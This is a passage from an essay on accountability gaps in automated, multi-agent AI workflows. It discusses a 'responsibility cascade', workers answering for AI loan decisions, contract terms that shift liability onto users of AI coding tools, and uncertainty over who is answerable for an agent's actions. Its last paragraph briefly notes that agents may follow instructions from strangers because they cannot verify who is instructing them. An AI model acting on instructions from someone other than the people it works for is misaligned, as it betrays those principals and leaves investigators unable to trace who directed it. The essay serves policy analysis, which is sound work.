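AI agents could make it even easier for everyone to blame someone else. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a 2026 framework in the journal *Digital Society* that calls this a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of an automated workflow. Suppose one agent plans a refund, a second looks up the account, a third sends the money, and an employee, the only person named in the record, approves a summary at the end. Each step takes the previous one's output as given, much as the ministers took their departments' assurances.

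SmarterArticles also describes interviews by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee with 16 American workers who used AI to support decisions. In some jobs the AI in effect approved or refused a loan, and the worker had to explain the result to the customer. One said the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". These workers had to answer for decisions they had little power to change, though the sample is too small to show how common this is.

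In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group published recommendations that a named human be accountable for every decision, and that companies govern the whole system, including its developers. These recommendations can conflict, but they are compatible if the named person can change the system. A company in a hurry may find it much easier to name someone than to give that person the power to make changes.

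Contracts already shift responsibility to users. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) cites a study by Treude of 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The providers consistently gave users the rights to the output and made them responsible for whether it was correct and legal. This is reasonable when a programmer checks a few suggested lines, but much less so when an agent plans and makes large changes by itself.

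*Agents of Chaos* (2026) asks whether an agent's owner, the user who triggered its actions or the organisation that deployed it should be responsible for those actions, and finds that current designs give no clear answer. Part of the difficulty is that today's agents can't reliably verify who is instructing them. If an agent can't distinguish its owner from a stranger, investigators may be unable to tell whose instruction it followed. Placing a legal duty on the right person is of little use if nobody can identify them.
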